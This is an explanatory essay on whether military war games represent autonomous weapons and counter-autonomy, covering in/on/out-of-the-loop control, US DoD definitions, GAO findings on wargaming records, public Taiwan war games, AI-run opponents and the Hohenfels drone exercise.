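# Autonomy and Counter-Autonomy in Military War Games, and the Shift from Man-in-the-Loop to Man-on-the-Loop Control

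## War games, autonomy and the kinds of human control

In a war game, people play commanders, make decisions and respond to the consequences, while no real forces move. Armed forces use war games to test plans and educate officers. They are also fielding weapons that can select and attack targets without a human approving each shot, and they are shifting operators from approving every action to supervising systems that act by themselves. Critics of military gaming claim that most games leave out both these weapons and the means of defeating them. Testing that claim requires careful definitions, because "war game", "autonomous" and "on the loop" each have several uses, and a game may include autonomy under one definition but not another.

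### Games, exercises and simulations

*Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023), a US Government Accountability Office review for Congress, distinguishes war games from two methods that people often confuse with them. A live exercise moves actual troops and equipment for training or evaluation. A simulation runs a model (a physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of something) through time, usually to produce numerical results.

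Suppose an air base has one battery of radar-guided guns to protect it from drones. In an exercise, the crew would fire the battery at target drones on a range, and their officers would learn how fast they reload and whether the radar works in rain. In a simulation, an analyst would enter the guns' rate of fire and the drones' speed into a computer and run the same raid a thousand times to find how many drones get through on average. In a war game, one person commands the base and another commands the attackers. The defender decides where to put the battery and whether to let it fire automatically, and the attacker may respond by sending a wave of cheap decoys first. The game is meant to examine these choices. According to GAO, Army guidance recommends gaming for problems that depend on human decisions, including subjective and irrational ones.

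The methods overlap. Some games run inside a computer program, a simulation can work out the results of players' moves, and US officials call one type of war game a "tabletop exercise". To tell the methods apart, it helps to ask whether people's decisions during play change what happens next, and whether real forces move.

The players are the people who make those decisions. The scenario is their starting situation, including who is fighting, where, with what forces and why. Many games then proceed in turns that each represent a period of time, such as six hours or a week, and each side states its moves for that period. Adjudication is how the game determines the results of those moves. Suppose the attacker sends twenty drones at the base. A fixed rule might give the battery a 70 per cent chance of stopping each drone and have someone roll dice. A computer model might calculate each engagement,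 or an umpire who knows air defence might rule that six got through. Switching the battery to automatic fire therefore changes the game only if the rule, the model or the umpire gives the switch some effect.

War games vary widely in size and purpose. Some involve a few people around a table for an afternoon, while a Navy logistics game that GAO observed in May 2022 had over 200 participants from more than 40 organisations. Analytic games are meant to yield insight into a problem, and educational games are meant to teach their players. Most US military games are classified, so claims about what most of them contain are hard to check.

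### Autonomy as delegated authority

An autonomous system, whether a machine or software, acts within authority that people have delegated to it and limited in advance. The battery at the air base becomes autonomous when its commander hands it the decision to fire. The limits might be a sector of sky, a height band, a list of target types and a time when the permission expires. The battery does not need to learn or understand anything to be autonomous in this sense.

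The base definition in Lundgren and Wood's *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is similar. It covers machine-based systems that, once activated and if they function properly, can pursue processes without human input at the time, in service of a goal, task or mission that a human deployer has set. They offer it because scholars and governments have no agreed definition. The most common one, shared by the Pentagon and the International Committee of the Red Cross, requires only that a weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It includes missile interceptors, missiles that home on radar emissions, and even landmines, so autonomous weapons in this sense have existed for decades. The British Ministry of Defence used a much narrower definition in 2017, reserving the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed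 it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry chose the definition so that it could say this.

The number of war games that contain autonomy depends on the definition used. Under the broad definition, a naval game in which ships carry automatic close-in guns already contains autonomy, even if no player ever thinks about it, whereas hardly any game could under the old British one. A narrower and more useful question is whether players can make decisions about the delegation of authority, exploit it or suffer from it.

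Counter-autonomy is any means of making an autonomous system fail in its mission, such as shooting it down, jamming its links, deceiving its sensors or undermining its operator's trust. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, has studied counter-autonomy as a separate subject.

### In, on and out of the loop

The term "loop" comes from control engineering, where a sensor feeds a controller, the controller commands an actuator, and the sensor picks up the result. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) cite a drawing by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his co-authors as perhaps one of the earliest to show such a loop, with a circuit that extends to a human who can monitor, operate or reprogram the machine. In the air-base battery, the radar is the sensor, the fire-control computer is the controller and the guns are the actuator.

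With a human in the loop ("man-in-the-loop" in older texts), the radar detects an object, and the computer classifies it as a hostile drone and aims the guns. The guns fire only if the operator approves that target.

With a human on the loop, the computer also fires the guns, without needing the operator's approval. The operator sees the same screen and can stop an engagement or shut down the whole battery.

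With the human out of the loop, the battery fires and nobody can intervene. The crew may have switched it on and taken shelter, an attacker may have cut the link to the control post, or the attack may be over before a person could react.

Time pressure is a major reason forces move from in-the-loop to on-the-loop control. Suppose the radar detects drones at 5 kilometres, the drones fly at 50 metres a second, and the guns must engage before they come within 1 kilometre. The operator then has 80 seconds, which is enough for one drone but leaves only four seconds each if twenty arrive together. A missile at 300 metres a second would cover the same 4 kilometres in about 13 seconds. Moving the operator onto the loop adds no time, since someone supervising twenty automatic engagements in 80 seconds still has four seconds for each. If time runs out, an in-the-loop battery lets drones through, while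 an on-the-loop battery fires on objects nobody has looked at.

### The categories of US policy

The main US policy document on such weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), sorts them into categories of its own. (A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 tasks the Pentagon with rewriting it, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.)

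- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a subclass of the autonomous kind, with a design that lets operators intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

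Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, matches in-the-loop control to the semi-autonomous category and on-the-loop control to the operator-supervised one. Out-of-the-loop control then matches autonomous weapons that lack the supervisory design. The air-base battery could fall into any of the three categories, depending on how its makers built it and how its crew sets it. On-the-loop control clearly suits air defence, and the directive's flow chart for reviewing weapons specifically identifies operator-supervised systems that defend crewed platforms and installations against time-critical or saturation attacks, which are too fast or too numerous to handle one by one.

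The match is loose for semi-autonomous weapons. The operator has to select the target but need not approve each shot, so a "fire and forget" missile that flies the last stretch alone still qualifies. The operator may also select a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as one model of tank. In a case Tan describes, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance found twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. If the swarm then searches the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether it is still attacking what a human selected. It may therefore no longer count as semi-autonomous, even though the weapon itself has not changed.

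Authors also use the labels inconsistently. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, treats "on-the-loop" and "semi-autonomous" as the same thing, which contradicts the directive, where supervised weapons are a kind of autonomous weapon. It also classes the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome as out of the loop, on the grounds that a human's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine". The two sources also disagree on substance, because the directive classifies a weapon by whether its design lets someone intervene, whereas the entry classifies it by whether anyone realistically could. The second test is hard to dismiss when a person has four seconds per drone.

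Other scholars treat human control as separate from autonomy. Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, which Lundgren and Wood quote and criticise, allows an autonomous weapon to operate with a human in, on or out of the loop, so "autonomous" describes what the machine can do and the loop describes how its users have set it. Sellers add to the confusion, as in Tan's example of the Altius drone, which is marketed as "on the loop" but reportedly run "in the loop". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the current directive dropped "human" before "operator" from its definition of an autonomous weapon, but the change seems to have little effect because the Department of Defense glossary defines an operator as a person.

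Wilson and colleagues would drop the loop metaphor for most purposes. They mainly target civilian decision software, such as systems that triage patients, and argue that it has no loop because the decision does not flow back to the sources of the data. That argument does not apply to a gun battery, whose radar, computer and guns form a loop. Their other complaint, which does apply, is that "on the loop" usually means that a human could intervene but need not, and the term does not specify what the person sees, when they can step in or whether stepping in would have any effect. They suggest asking instead whether the machine acts by default unless someone halts it, or needs a positive instruction.

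### Veto and referral

Judged by that question, systems that pass as "on the loop" fall into two kinds. In a veto system, the operator watches every engagement and can stop any of them. In a referral system, the software handles the cases it rates as routine and refers only those it rates as critical to the operator. The operator of a veto system has twenty drones on the screen and a stop button, while the operator of a referral system may have an empty screen until the battery meets, say, an object with a drone's speed but an airliner's radar signature.

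A scale from 1978 makes the difference easier to see. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers at MIT who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, set out ten levels of automation:

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The human does the whole job up to handing it to the computer for execution |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer works out the options and suggests one |
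| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the human may or may not carry out |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the human in time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports afterwards |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the human asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports only what its program selects for the human |
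| 10 | The computer does the job if its program so determines, and reports on the same terms as at level 9 |

Level 5 (approval) and level 6 (veto) differ only in what happens when the human does nothing.

The battery's level for a referred object depends on what it does if the operator doesn't answer. It handles routine drones at level 7 or above, because it fires first and the operator hears of it later or not at all. For a referred object, it drops back to level 5 if the guns hold fire until the operator answers, which is in-the-loop control again. If it instead fires after ten seconds without an answer, the operator has only a timed veto, which is level 6, even though the operator's screen could look the same in both cases.

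How well a referral system works depends largely on who decides what gets referred. Suppose an air-defense battery's software tracks 1,000 objects in a month, refers ten to the operator and handles the other 990 alone. The operator may judge all ten correctly. But if five of the 990 were friendly aircraft that the software classified as hostile with high confidence, the operator had no chance to save them, because the software did not refer cases in which its confidence was high.

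Several people share that decision, mostly well before any shooting. Engineers set the confidence level below which the software refers a case, and a commander chooses the control mode, which determines what the battery may do alone. The software then applies both settings to each object on the radar. Some referral rules are easier to check than others. Under one of the review criteria in the Department of Defense directive, in effect a referral rule, a system that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander and operator intended must end it or "obtain additional operator input". A clock and a map are enough to check whether a battery has exceeded those limits. "Critical" is a much harder trigger to apply, because the software must detect that a case is unusual before referring it, and it will not refer an object that resembles an ordinary drone closely enough.

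## How far war games leave autonomy out

Most US military war games are classified, so outsiders cannot find out how many games there are or how many include autonomy. Without both numbers, they cannot show that most war games omit it.

The Pentagon would also struggle to count the war games that include autonomous weapons. GAO found that no single office oversees all of the department's war games. In 2015 the deputy secretary of defense ordered a central repository of information about them, but the Joint Staff officials who manage it told GAO that its entries are incomplete. Only sponsors who take money from one dedicated fund have to file entries. Other officials said they did not file any, partly because too few people took part for the repository to be useful. Several wargaming officials had never heard of it, and some believed that nobody maintained it any more. The Army, the Navy and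 the National Reconnaissance Office kept separate databases and had no routine way to share data. Some results are never recorded or never leave the organisation that produced them, so officials cannot properly compare all games about one adversary or scenario.

Between August 2021 and April 2023, GAO's auditors collected data on games held in fiscal years 2017 to 2021, gathered documents and interviews from more than 50 organisations, and watched two games in person: the Navy logistics game and an Army game in Pennsylvania about operations beyond 2035. Their sample of organisations does not support statistical generalisation. They also left out educational games, which matters here because half of the complaint is about how commanders learn. They asked about the scope of gaming, the use of outside providers and quality, but not about which weapons the games contained. The review is therefore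 good evidence that the records are poor, but it does not show whether the games left autonomy out.

GAO found ten sets of wargaming guidance in use that shared 13 principles, but no service had standard education or qualifications for the people who design and run games. Officials had trouble finding qualified people to play the enemy. In one case, a federally funded research centre knew too little about certain underwater capabilities to adjudicate the players' moves. In another, a military command began to suspect that an aerospace contractor was using a game to promote systems it sold. Such weaknesses could keep a new kind of weapon out of a game, though the last case suggests they could also let one in because a contractor wants to sell it.

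The Department of Defense agreed with all ten of GAO's recommendations. GAO reported that seven were still open as of December 2025 and that it had received no update on any of them. The three it has closed concern education and qualifications in the Navy, the Air Force and the Space Force. The Navy, for example, set requirements for game directors, developers and analysts in 2023 and added a two-week introductory course in 2026. All three recommendations that would make games easier to count remain open. They call for a common approach to sharing data, a lead organisation to keep a master calendar, and a requirement to report planned games to that organisation.

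The remaining evidence comes from publicly described games, which may feature autonomous weapons more or less often than classified ones do. The Air Force runs a series of games in even-numbered years that looks further ahead and concentrates on technology, and officials told GAO that its lessons have gone into technology development. Autonomous weapons are probably most likely to appear in that series, so a public sample could understate how common they are. But think tanks choose topical subjects such as drones, so the sample could also overstate it. The Marine Corps said that it would publish unclassified versions of all its service-level game reports within 90 days of each game, which could make the public sample more representative.

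### Four degrees of inclusion

Even a complete list of war games would not show how far they leave autonomy out, because a game can include autonomy to four different degrees. The air base with its battery of guns illustrates these degrees.

1. **An uncrewed vehicle is an ordinary piece.** The attacker's drones have a speed, a range and a chance of hitting, exactly as piloted aircraft would. If someone crossed out "drone" and wrote "jet", the game would play the same way.
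2. **Autonomy changes a statistic.** The battery stops 85 per cent of drones on automatic fire and 70 per cent otherwise, or the attacker's drones keep flying when the defender jams their radio links. The players feel the effect but have no decision to make about it.
3. **The control mode is a player's choice.** Each turn, the defender decides whether the battery must ask before it fires, and the adjudication takes that decision into account.
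4. **Machine error and counter-autonomy are events in play.** The battery may shoot at a friendly aircraft on its way home, and the attacker can try to provoke such mistakes.

A choice of control mode means little in a game where machines never make mistakes. Suppose an air-defence battery facing a raid of twenty drones stops 17 on average in automatic mode and 14 when a human approves each shot. If that is the only difference, every sensible player will switch to automatic on the first turn and stay there. If automatic fire also carries a one-in-ten chance per raid of shooting down a friendly aircraft, the defender has to weigh that risk against stopping three more drones. The attacker may then send drones along the route the defender's aircraft use to return, which raises the chance to one in two. If the defender responds by going back to approving each shot, the attacker has removed the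 advantage of automatic fire without damaging the guns.

The complaint that war games leave out autonomy is weak if it means that the games contain no uncrewed vehicles, but much more serious if it means that players never set a control mode or face a machine's mistakes.

### What the public games contain

Grades based on published summaries are provisional, because a rulebook could contain a rule about control modes that the summary omits. They show how far the available evidence suggests a game leaves autonomy out.

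In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) gamed a Chinese landing on Taiwan 24 times for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research organisation in Washington. In most scenarios the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion, but CSIS reports that the American-led side lost tens of thousands of troops, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships in doing so. These results do not depend on whether a human or a machine authorised a shot, and they are not evidence for any of the four degrees. Commenting from outside the game in Naval News' *CSIS Wargame*, William Murray, a professor at the US Naval War College, argued that Taiwan needs weapons that are "almost autonomous", such as explosive uncrewed boats, sea mines and kamikaze drones. That was advice to Taiwan about what to buy, so it does not raise the game's grade.

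CSIS followed it with a game about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan and played it 26 times with a wide variety of scenarios. CSIS's *Lights Out?* stresses the island's vulnerable energy supply and the danger that a blockade would grow into a large war. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel who worked on both games, said at CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that many of the scenarios produced huge convoy battles, which he compared with those of the Second World War. A blockade would be a good setting for a game about delegation, since a commander might let an uncrewed boat follow a merchant ship by itself but not fire on it. But again, the main findings give no evidence that players faced such a decision.

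At the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, Stacie Pettyjohn, Hannah Dennis and Molly Campbell ran a tabletop exercise on the use of drones in a war over Taiwan. Their report, *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), examines how the United States, Taiwan and China could each use them. They concluded that drones would play a critical role in several important missions, and identified the drones and counter-drone measures that the United States and Taiwan would need (CNAS, 2024). In *How underwater drones could shape a potential Taiwan-China conflict*, O'Donnell (2024) wrote that the game suggested underwater drones and "increased levels of autonomy" would shape such a war.

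This clearly reaches the first degree, and probably the second if the more autonomous drones could do things in the game that the others could not. Anything higher would require evidence that a player had to choose how much to delegate. The conclusion that future drones will be more autonomous is not evidence of that, because it could have come from discussing the scenario afterwards.

A year later, Pettyjohn and Campbell published *Countering the Swarm*, a report on defence against drones. It draws on ten years of defence spending, recent fighting in the Middle East and a game between the United States and China, and it finds the US military unprepared for drone attacks, according to CNAS (2025). Counter-drone defence only partly overlaps with counter-autonomy. A gun can shoot down a drone whether or not the drone has a pilot, while a decoy built to fool target-recognition software works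 only on a drone that uses such software. Without evidence that the game included measures of the second kind, it does not belong at the fourth degree, because it shows only a drone threat and a defence against it, with the drones as ordinary pieces.

The best evidence against the blunt claim that war games leave autonomy out comes from the US Air Force. TWZ's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames* describes Air Force games, some run with outside organisations, in which swarms of fairly cheap, networked and highly autonomous drones were decisive in defending Taiwan. Autonomy evidently affected the result, at least as part of what made the swarms useful, which corresponds to the second degree. RAND, a research organisation that works for the Pentagon, has gamed autonomous systems in more detail.

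Drones are central in three of these five cases, and in two of the three autonomy seems to have given them an advantage. None of the five provides evidence that players set a control mode or had to deal with the consequences of a machine's mistakes. This small sample of public games, all American and all about a war with China, cannot support a claim about "most" games, but it does make the narrower complaint plausible.

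### AI that plays the game

Artificial intelligence is spreading quickly in wargaming, but mostly as a player, assistant or analyst. These uses can grow for years without any change to the weapons in the games.

In the Marine Corps' "Mindgame" tournament, for example, US Marines and other members of the armed forces will play online against an AI-controlled enemy commander, in games with drone swarms and carrier strike groups, according to *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026). The tournament is scheduled to run from December 1, 2026 to April 1, 2027. Strategy Robot built the opponent, which uses game-theory techniques to generate plans and revise them during the game, instead of following a script as an ordinary computer opponent would. Afterwards, players can discuss their decisions with a large language model that has the game data.

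Here the AI plays the enemy commander, a role a human expert would otherwise fill. That may ease the shortage of qualified enemy players that GAO described, but it has no bearing on how the swarms work. The Marine Corps announcement, as Harper reports it, describes how the opponent reasons but mentions no control mode for the swarms, so the tournament offers evidence only for the first degree. It would reach the third if players could decide what a swarm may attack without human approval. Beating the AI would not teach counter-autonomy in any useful sense either, because a player who wins by exploiting a blind spot in Strategy Robot's software learns something about that software but probably nothing about the drones that China might send across the Taiwan Strait.

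In November 2025 the Air Force asked industry for systems in which AI agents would represent "every entity" in a game. The agents would respond to events in real time and play against each other or with or against humans. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that Eliahu Niewood, who directs the service's studies and analysis, wants to apply AI to both sides of a game. Niewood also hopes that AI "personas" of commanders and operators could help represent the fog of war, which he said war gamers do not really know how to include even in games about US forces.

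A war game in which agents control every entity can still, in a sense, leave autonomy out. One agent would fly the drone swarm and another would stand in for the crew of a piloted bomber, and both would act without asking a human player. The game would then not distinguish an autonomous weapon from a crewed one unless its designers limited what the swarm's agent may do without approval and gave it the kinds of errors such a machine makes. The bomber crew's agent would need different limits and errors.

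Niewood came close to this point when he noted that an adversary's guardrails may differ from American ones, and the Air Force is working with the intelligence agencies to understand how adversaries might use AI in war. A game could turn that difference into a rule, such as by letting Chinese drones strike without approval but requiring it for American ones. In Losey's account, this is still an intention, and the stated aim is to simulate enemy decisions well. A designer could do that without introducing control modes.

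### The Ukrainian drone teams in Germany

Live exercises also provide evidence that armies neglect drones. They are not war games, so they don't add to the count, but they can reveal threats that a force missed in its earlier preparation.

In April and May 2026, around 3,500 US personnel, mainly from an armoured brigade of the 1st Cavalry Division, took part in the Combined Resolve exercise at Hohenfels in Bavaria. The opposing force included drone operators from Nemesis, a Ukrainian regiment with long combat experience. Mint's *US and Ukrainian forces went head-to-head in an exercise. Ukraine's drones won*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, cites US officials and a participant as saying that the Ukrainians "eliminated" the brigade. Reconnaissance drones spotted the armoured vehicles by the dust they raised, then other drones attacked by dropping explosives or crashing into their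 targets. The Americans lost vehicles so fast that the organisers had to send them back in as new units to keep the exercise going.

Nobody used live explosives in the exercise, so a drone typically hovered over a vehicle or flew close to it until an observer awarded a kill. This may overstate the drones' effectiveness somewhat, because in combat some would miss or carry a charge that failed to go off. The adjudication also left out autonomy, since the observer would award the same kill whether a person or a computer had flown the drone there.

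Captain Allan Watson, who commanded one of the brigade's companies, disputed the newspaper's account in Task & Purpose's *My unit took on Ukraine's 'Nemesis' drone hunters. Here's what really happened*. He acknowledged that his company lost Bradley fighting vehicles, tanks and some of their crews, and that it lacked the counter-drone equipment he would have wanted. But he said the article did not fully capture how his soldiers performed and what they learned. Within hours they hid vehicles under trees and spread out, and they later crossed steep, wooded slopes that mechanised units usually avoid. He rejected the conclusion that heavy armour is obsolete, because it had protected his crews and carried them through difficult ground.

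The two accounts conflict less than the headline suggests. The newspaper also reported that the brigade improved, and that the Ukrainians changed sides halfway through and helped the Americans attack. The newspaper relied heavily on unnamed sources, while Watson wrote about his own company and had an interest in its reputation. The accounts disagree about the task. The newspaper said the Americans had to attack a defended position, but Watson wrote that his company spent its first days preparing a defence and attacked only on the sixth day, with the Ukrainians by then on its side.

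The brigade's commander and six of his officers later published figures in *Military Review*. As Centrum.cz's *Nemesis proti Greywolf* summarises them, enemy drones made contact more than 750 times, and drones caused about 70 per cent of the brigade's losses in the first three days, either directly or by guiding artillery. El Español's *Operadores ucranianos de drones asombran al US Army en un ejercicio* (2026) reports that the drones' share then fell below 30 per cent. The share could have fallen because other weapons caused more losses, even if drones did as much damage as before. But the Army official quoted by the newspaper also said that the troops had become better at hiding, dispersing and electronic warfare, so at least part of the improvement was probably real.

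The improvement had drawbacks. Crews turned off the system that shows where friendly units are, used their radios less and disconnected satellite links so that the enemy could not detect their signals. Resupply took twice as long as planned. The crews' jammers and other counter-drone equipment protected areas up to two kilometres wide, but worked only from fixed positions and were practically useless against drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable.

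Other units have had similar trouble. Ukrainian operators easily defeated British, Estonian and other NATO troops in a Baltic exercise in May 2025, according to Mint. DefenseScoop's *Army's heavy units face counter-drone capability gaps* (2026) reports on a different US armoured brigade that trained in the Mojave Desert, where one commander warned that without a rapid answer to enemy drones "we're not going to be successful at continuing to maneuver". The Army seems to have recognised the problem. By September 2026, Ukrainians were embedding with US forces during drills in Germany to teach them drone warfare, according to ABC News' *Ukrainians embed with US forces during drills* (2026). However, the brigade at Hohenfels had standard equipment, and the Army official said that newer brigades with the latest gear had done much better in exercises. The results therefore show a serious gap in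 how armoured units prepare for drones, but not necessarily across the whole Army.

The exercises reveal much less about autonomy, because human operators flew the Ukrainian drones. Even the most interesting case of delegation at Hohenfels was between people. The brigade and an experimental drone battalion flew more than 700 drones of their own, which overloaded the headquarters' systems, and nobody knew how many were in the air at once. The brigade stopped directing individual drones, gave its drone units clear priorities and let them hunt for targets within their authority. A commander who does this has moved from approving actions to supervising them, but the subordinates are soldiers who can understand an order's purpose and report when something looks wrong.

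The Americans could also attack the drones' human pilots. The brigade made the enemy's drone control stations a priority target, and Watson wrote that the skies cleared once his troops manoeuvred against the Nemesis operators. Against drones that select their own targets, that tactic would have to succeed before launch, because killing the crew afterwards would not bring the drones down.

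## Why autonomy drops out when a game is built

The organisers of a live exercise can add drones by inviting a unit that flies them, as they did at Hohenfels, but a war game contains only what its designers write into it. To include an autonomous weapon, they have to decide what it can do, how it can fail and which settings a player controls, usually months before anyone plays.

Heckmann's *Air Force Leveraging AI for Advanced Wargaming* (2026) reports how Thomas Lawhead, a senior strategy official in the US Air Force, described his service's traditional process. Staff spend six months to a year working out each side's forces and supplies, who will referee and how the referee will decide results. The game can then last for weeks, with people sitting around a table after each move to judge who won and what each side has left. All this yields what Lawhead called a "Monte Carlo" of one. (A Monte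 Carlo analysis runs a model many times with different random numbers to show the spread of results.)

Autonomy can drop out of a war game at any step, from commissioning the game to reporting its results. Officials, auditors and professional gamers have documented weaknesses at most of these steps, but rarely with autonomous weapons in mind. The claim that these weaknesses cause autonomy to drop out is therefore usually an inference.

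### The sponsor's question and the scenario

A game starts with a sponsor's question. Appleget, Kline and Burks, who teach at the US Naval Postgraduate School, write that analytic games produce findings in response to the sponsor's tasking. If a sponsor asks whether a port can supply a fleet with fuel, the designers have little reason to write rules about who authorises the port's guns to fire. We can only guess that few sponsors ask about control modes, because nobody has published a survey of their questions.

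Lack of time also limits which scenarios staff can game. US planning doctrine requires them to game each possible course of action against both the enemy's most likely response and the most dangerous one, so a plan with three courses of action needs six games. According to Appleget and colleagues, staff play one at best, with the commander's favourite course against the enemy's most likely response. An enemy who tricks automatic guns into shooting down friendly aircraft would probably appear in one of the five games that staff don't play. Money is another constraint. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* puts the cost of a typical official analytic game at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars.

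Sponsors may also want a particular answer. In *Is the Department of Defense Making Enough Progress in Wargaming?*, Wong and Heath (2021) asked whether the services' games invariably "validate" the service's own concept or help justify weapons it is already buying. They posed this as a question for the Pentagon to investigate, which is not evidence that the bias exists. Such a bias would not necessarily keep drones out of a game. A sponsor buying a drone swarm would want it included, but might not want a rule under which the swarm attacks the wrong ships.

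The designers then choose a year, which largely determines the forces. If the year is near, they can use existing weapons and leave out those still in development. A more distant year lets them include future weapons, but they must guess how well these will work.

The scenario can also remove a decision from play by settling it in advance. In the CSIS invasion game, the players represented military commands, and the designers fixed the political limits. In some versions, Cancian and colleagues barred US forces from attacking the Chinese mainland because of concerns about nuclear escalation. A control mode is also a permission to use force, so designers could easily fix it in the same way. They could compare games with different control modes, but no player would have to choose between them.

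### Missing performance data

Designers need numbers to settle the results of combat between players. Cancian and colleagues took theirs partly from history, such as the number of sorties aircraft flew per day in the 1991 Gulf War. They also estimated each weapon's probability of destroying its target, using test data where available and expert opinion otherwise.

For supersonic anti-ship missiles, for example, the team assumed that 15 per cent would fail at launch. The defending ships would fire two interceptors at each missile, each with a 70 per cent chance of hitting, so at least one would hit 91 per cent of the time. Of the missiles that got past, 10 per cent would miss because of faulty guidance, and close-in defences and electronic warfare would together be 70 per cent effective. The team turned these estimates into a table for a 20-sided die. For each salvo of 25 missiles, a roll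 of 1 to 6 meant no hits, 7 to 13 meant one hit, and 20 meant the whole group of ships was destroyed.

A ship's radar can first detect a sea-skimming missile at about 20 kilometres. At 2,400 kilometres an hour, the missile arrives 30 seconds later, so whether the crew has to approve each interceptor could matter a great deal. The game's designers allowed a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophic error by the defenders, such as failing to react in time. But the game's table has only one set of results, so a player could not reduce that chance by putting the ships on automatic. To offer that choice, the designers would have needed to know how much automatic fire helps and how often it hits friendly aircraft.

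Such figures are hard to get even for ordinary weapons. Cancian and colleagues note that no real-world data exist on how the Chinese missile in their example performs against an American destroyer. *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) reports that experts at the US Naval War College meet to agree on probabilities for common engagements, which umpires look up during games. An engagement that nobody thought common, such as a decoy against target-recognition software, may have no entry. At a forum on adjudication at the college, one professor called the Navy's research "siloed" and said that a lack of standards made its existing data difficult to locate and use.

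A lack of data leads designers to treat an autonomous vehicle as a crewed one. Suppose a designer has to represent an uncrewed tank that chooses its own targets and has the same gun as a crewed tank. If trials of the crewed tank show a 60 per cent chance of a hit at a certain range, the designer can defend using that figure for both. But the designer has no figure for how often the uncrewed tank fires at a wreck, a tractor or a friendly vehicle. If the designer enters 5 per cent, the sponsor may ask where the number came from, and a losing player may blame the defeat on it. If the designer enters nothing, probably nobody will complain, but the uncrewed tank then plays exactly like a crewed one, except that no crew die when it is destroyed. Omitting the figure therefore amounts to assuming that the software makes no more mistakes than a crew.

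This account of designers' motives is an inference, but it fits RAND's experience. For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues had to change a commercial game's rules and engagement statistics to include autonomous vehicles. One of them, Barnett, writes in *On the Advantages of Incorporating AI Systems into Wargames* that commercial games can represent the behaviour of AI systems at a "macro level", but that representing the details requires a lot of data and an understanding of the systems.

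Designers can include machine errors even when they lack data on how often those errors occur. Cancian and colleagues suspected that a 70 per cent success rate was too optimistic for the interceptors, so they also examined a case in which interception worked less well. A designer could similarly play a game with a machine error rate of 1 per cent, then with 10 per cent, and see whether the players' choices change. CSIS played its game 24 times, but a game played only once, a "Monte Carlo" of one, does not allow such comparisons.

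### 30,240 decisions in one turn

In the CSIS invasion game, the teams gave orders for three and a half days at a time, and most games covered three to four weeks (Vermilion China, *CSIS Wargame Analysis*). The commercial game Next War: Taiwan has turns of the same length (Rocky Mountain Navy, *Wargame SITREP 26-02 ~Taiwan Military Options*, 2026). Players in GE 26, a large Air Force game that ended in March 2026, made 24-hour moves (U.S. Air Force, *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability*, 2026).

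Suppose an autonomous battery decides every ten seconds whether to engage a target. It would make 8,640 decisions in a 24-hour move and 30,240 in a turn of three and a half days. No real battery fights without a pause, but even if raids kept it busy for only ten minutes a day, it would make 210 decisions in the longer turn.

The game settles all of these decisions in one result, such as "the battery stopped 80 per cent of the drones and used most of its ammunition". The player gives orders beforehand and sees the total afterwards. The battery never asks for permission to fire, so the game does not distinguish between approving shots and supervising them.

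Designers have good reasons for long turns. Mark Cancian told Army Times (*In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost*, 2022) that anything meaningful on the ground "happens in weeks or even months", and noted that the battle for Okinawa in the Second World War lasted almost three months. A four-week campaign played in ten-second turns would need 241,920 turns, which would take 168 days of nonstop play at one minute per turn.

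Even when turns are long, the player could set the control mode as a standing order at the start of each turn, and the umpire could use a different column of the table for each mode. Long turns also make rare errors easier to represent. Suppose automatic fire shoots down a friendly aircraft once in 10,000 decisions. In one raid with 20 decisions, the chance is 1 in 500, and a designer might reasonably ignore it. But 50 batteries that each make 210 decisions in a turn would make 10,500 in total, and would shoot down about one friendly aircraft per turn. A campaign game leaves out individual decisions because there are too many of them, but it leaves out the control mode only if the designers provide no separate results for it.

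Supervision itself is much harder to keep in a game. If each turn represents half a week, players cannot act out a referral that an operator has four seconds to answer. Designers would have to play a single raid as a separate game, repeat it with different operators and put the results into the campaign game's table. This would extend a method from the 1920s and 1930s, when the Naval War College derived hit probabilities from real tests of bombers and ships' guns and built them into its larger games.

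### Players and secrecy

Players can set a control mode only if their roles include that authority. A theatre commander would not normally decide how one battery fires, and a campaign game may have nobody playing the officer who would. Games about delegation policy have the opposite problem because they need senior players. *Wargaming Needs AI. The Department of War Isn’t Ready*, an article by the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, begins with an imagined Pentagon game in which substitutes have replaced generals and undersecretaries. The scene is an illustration and gives no figures. The group also complains that decision-makers from other agencies rarely take part in games that explore operations they would have to authorise.

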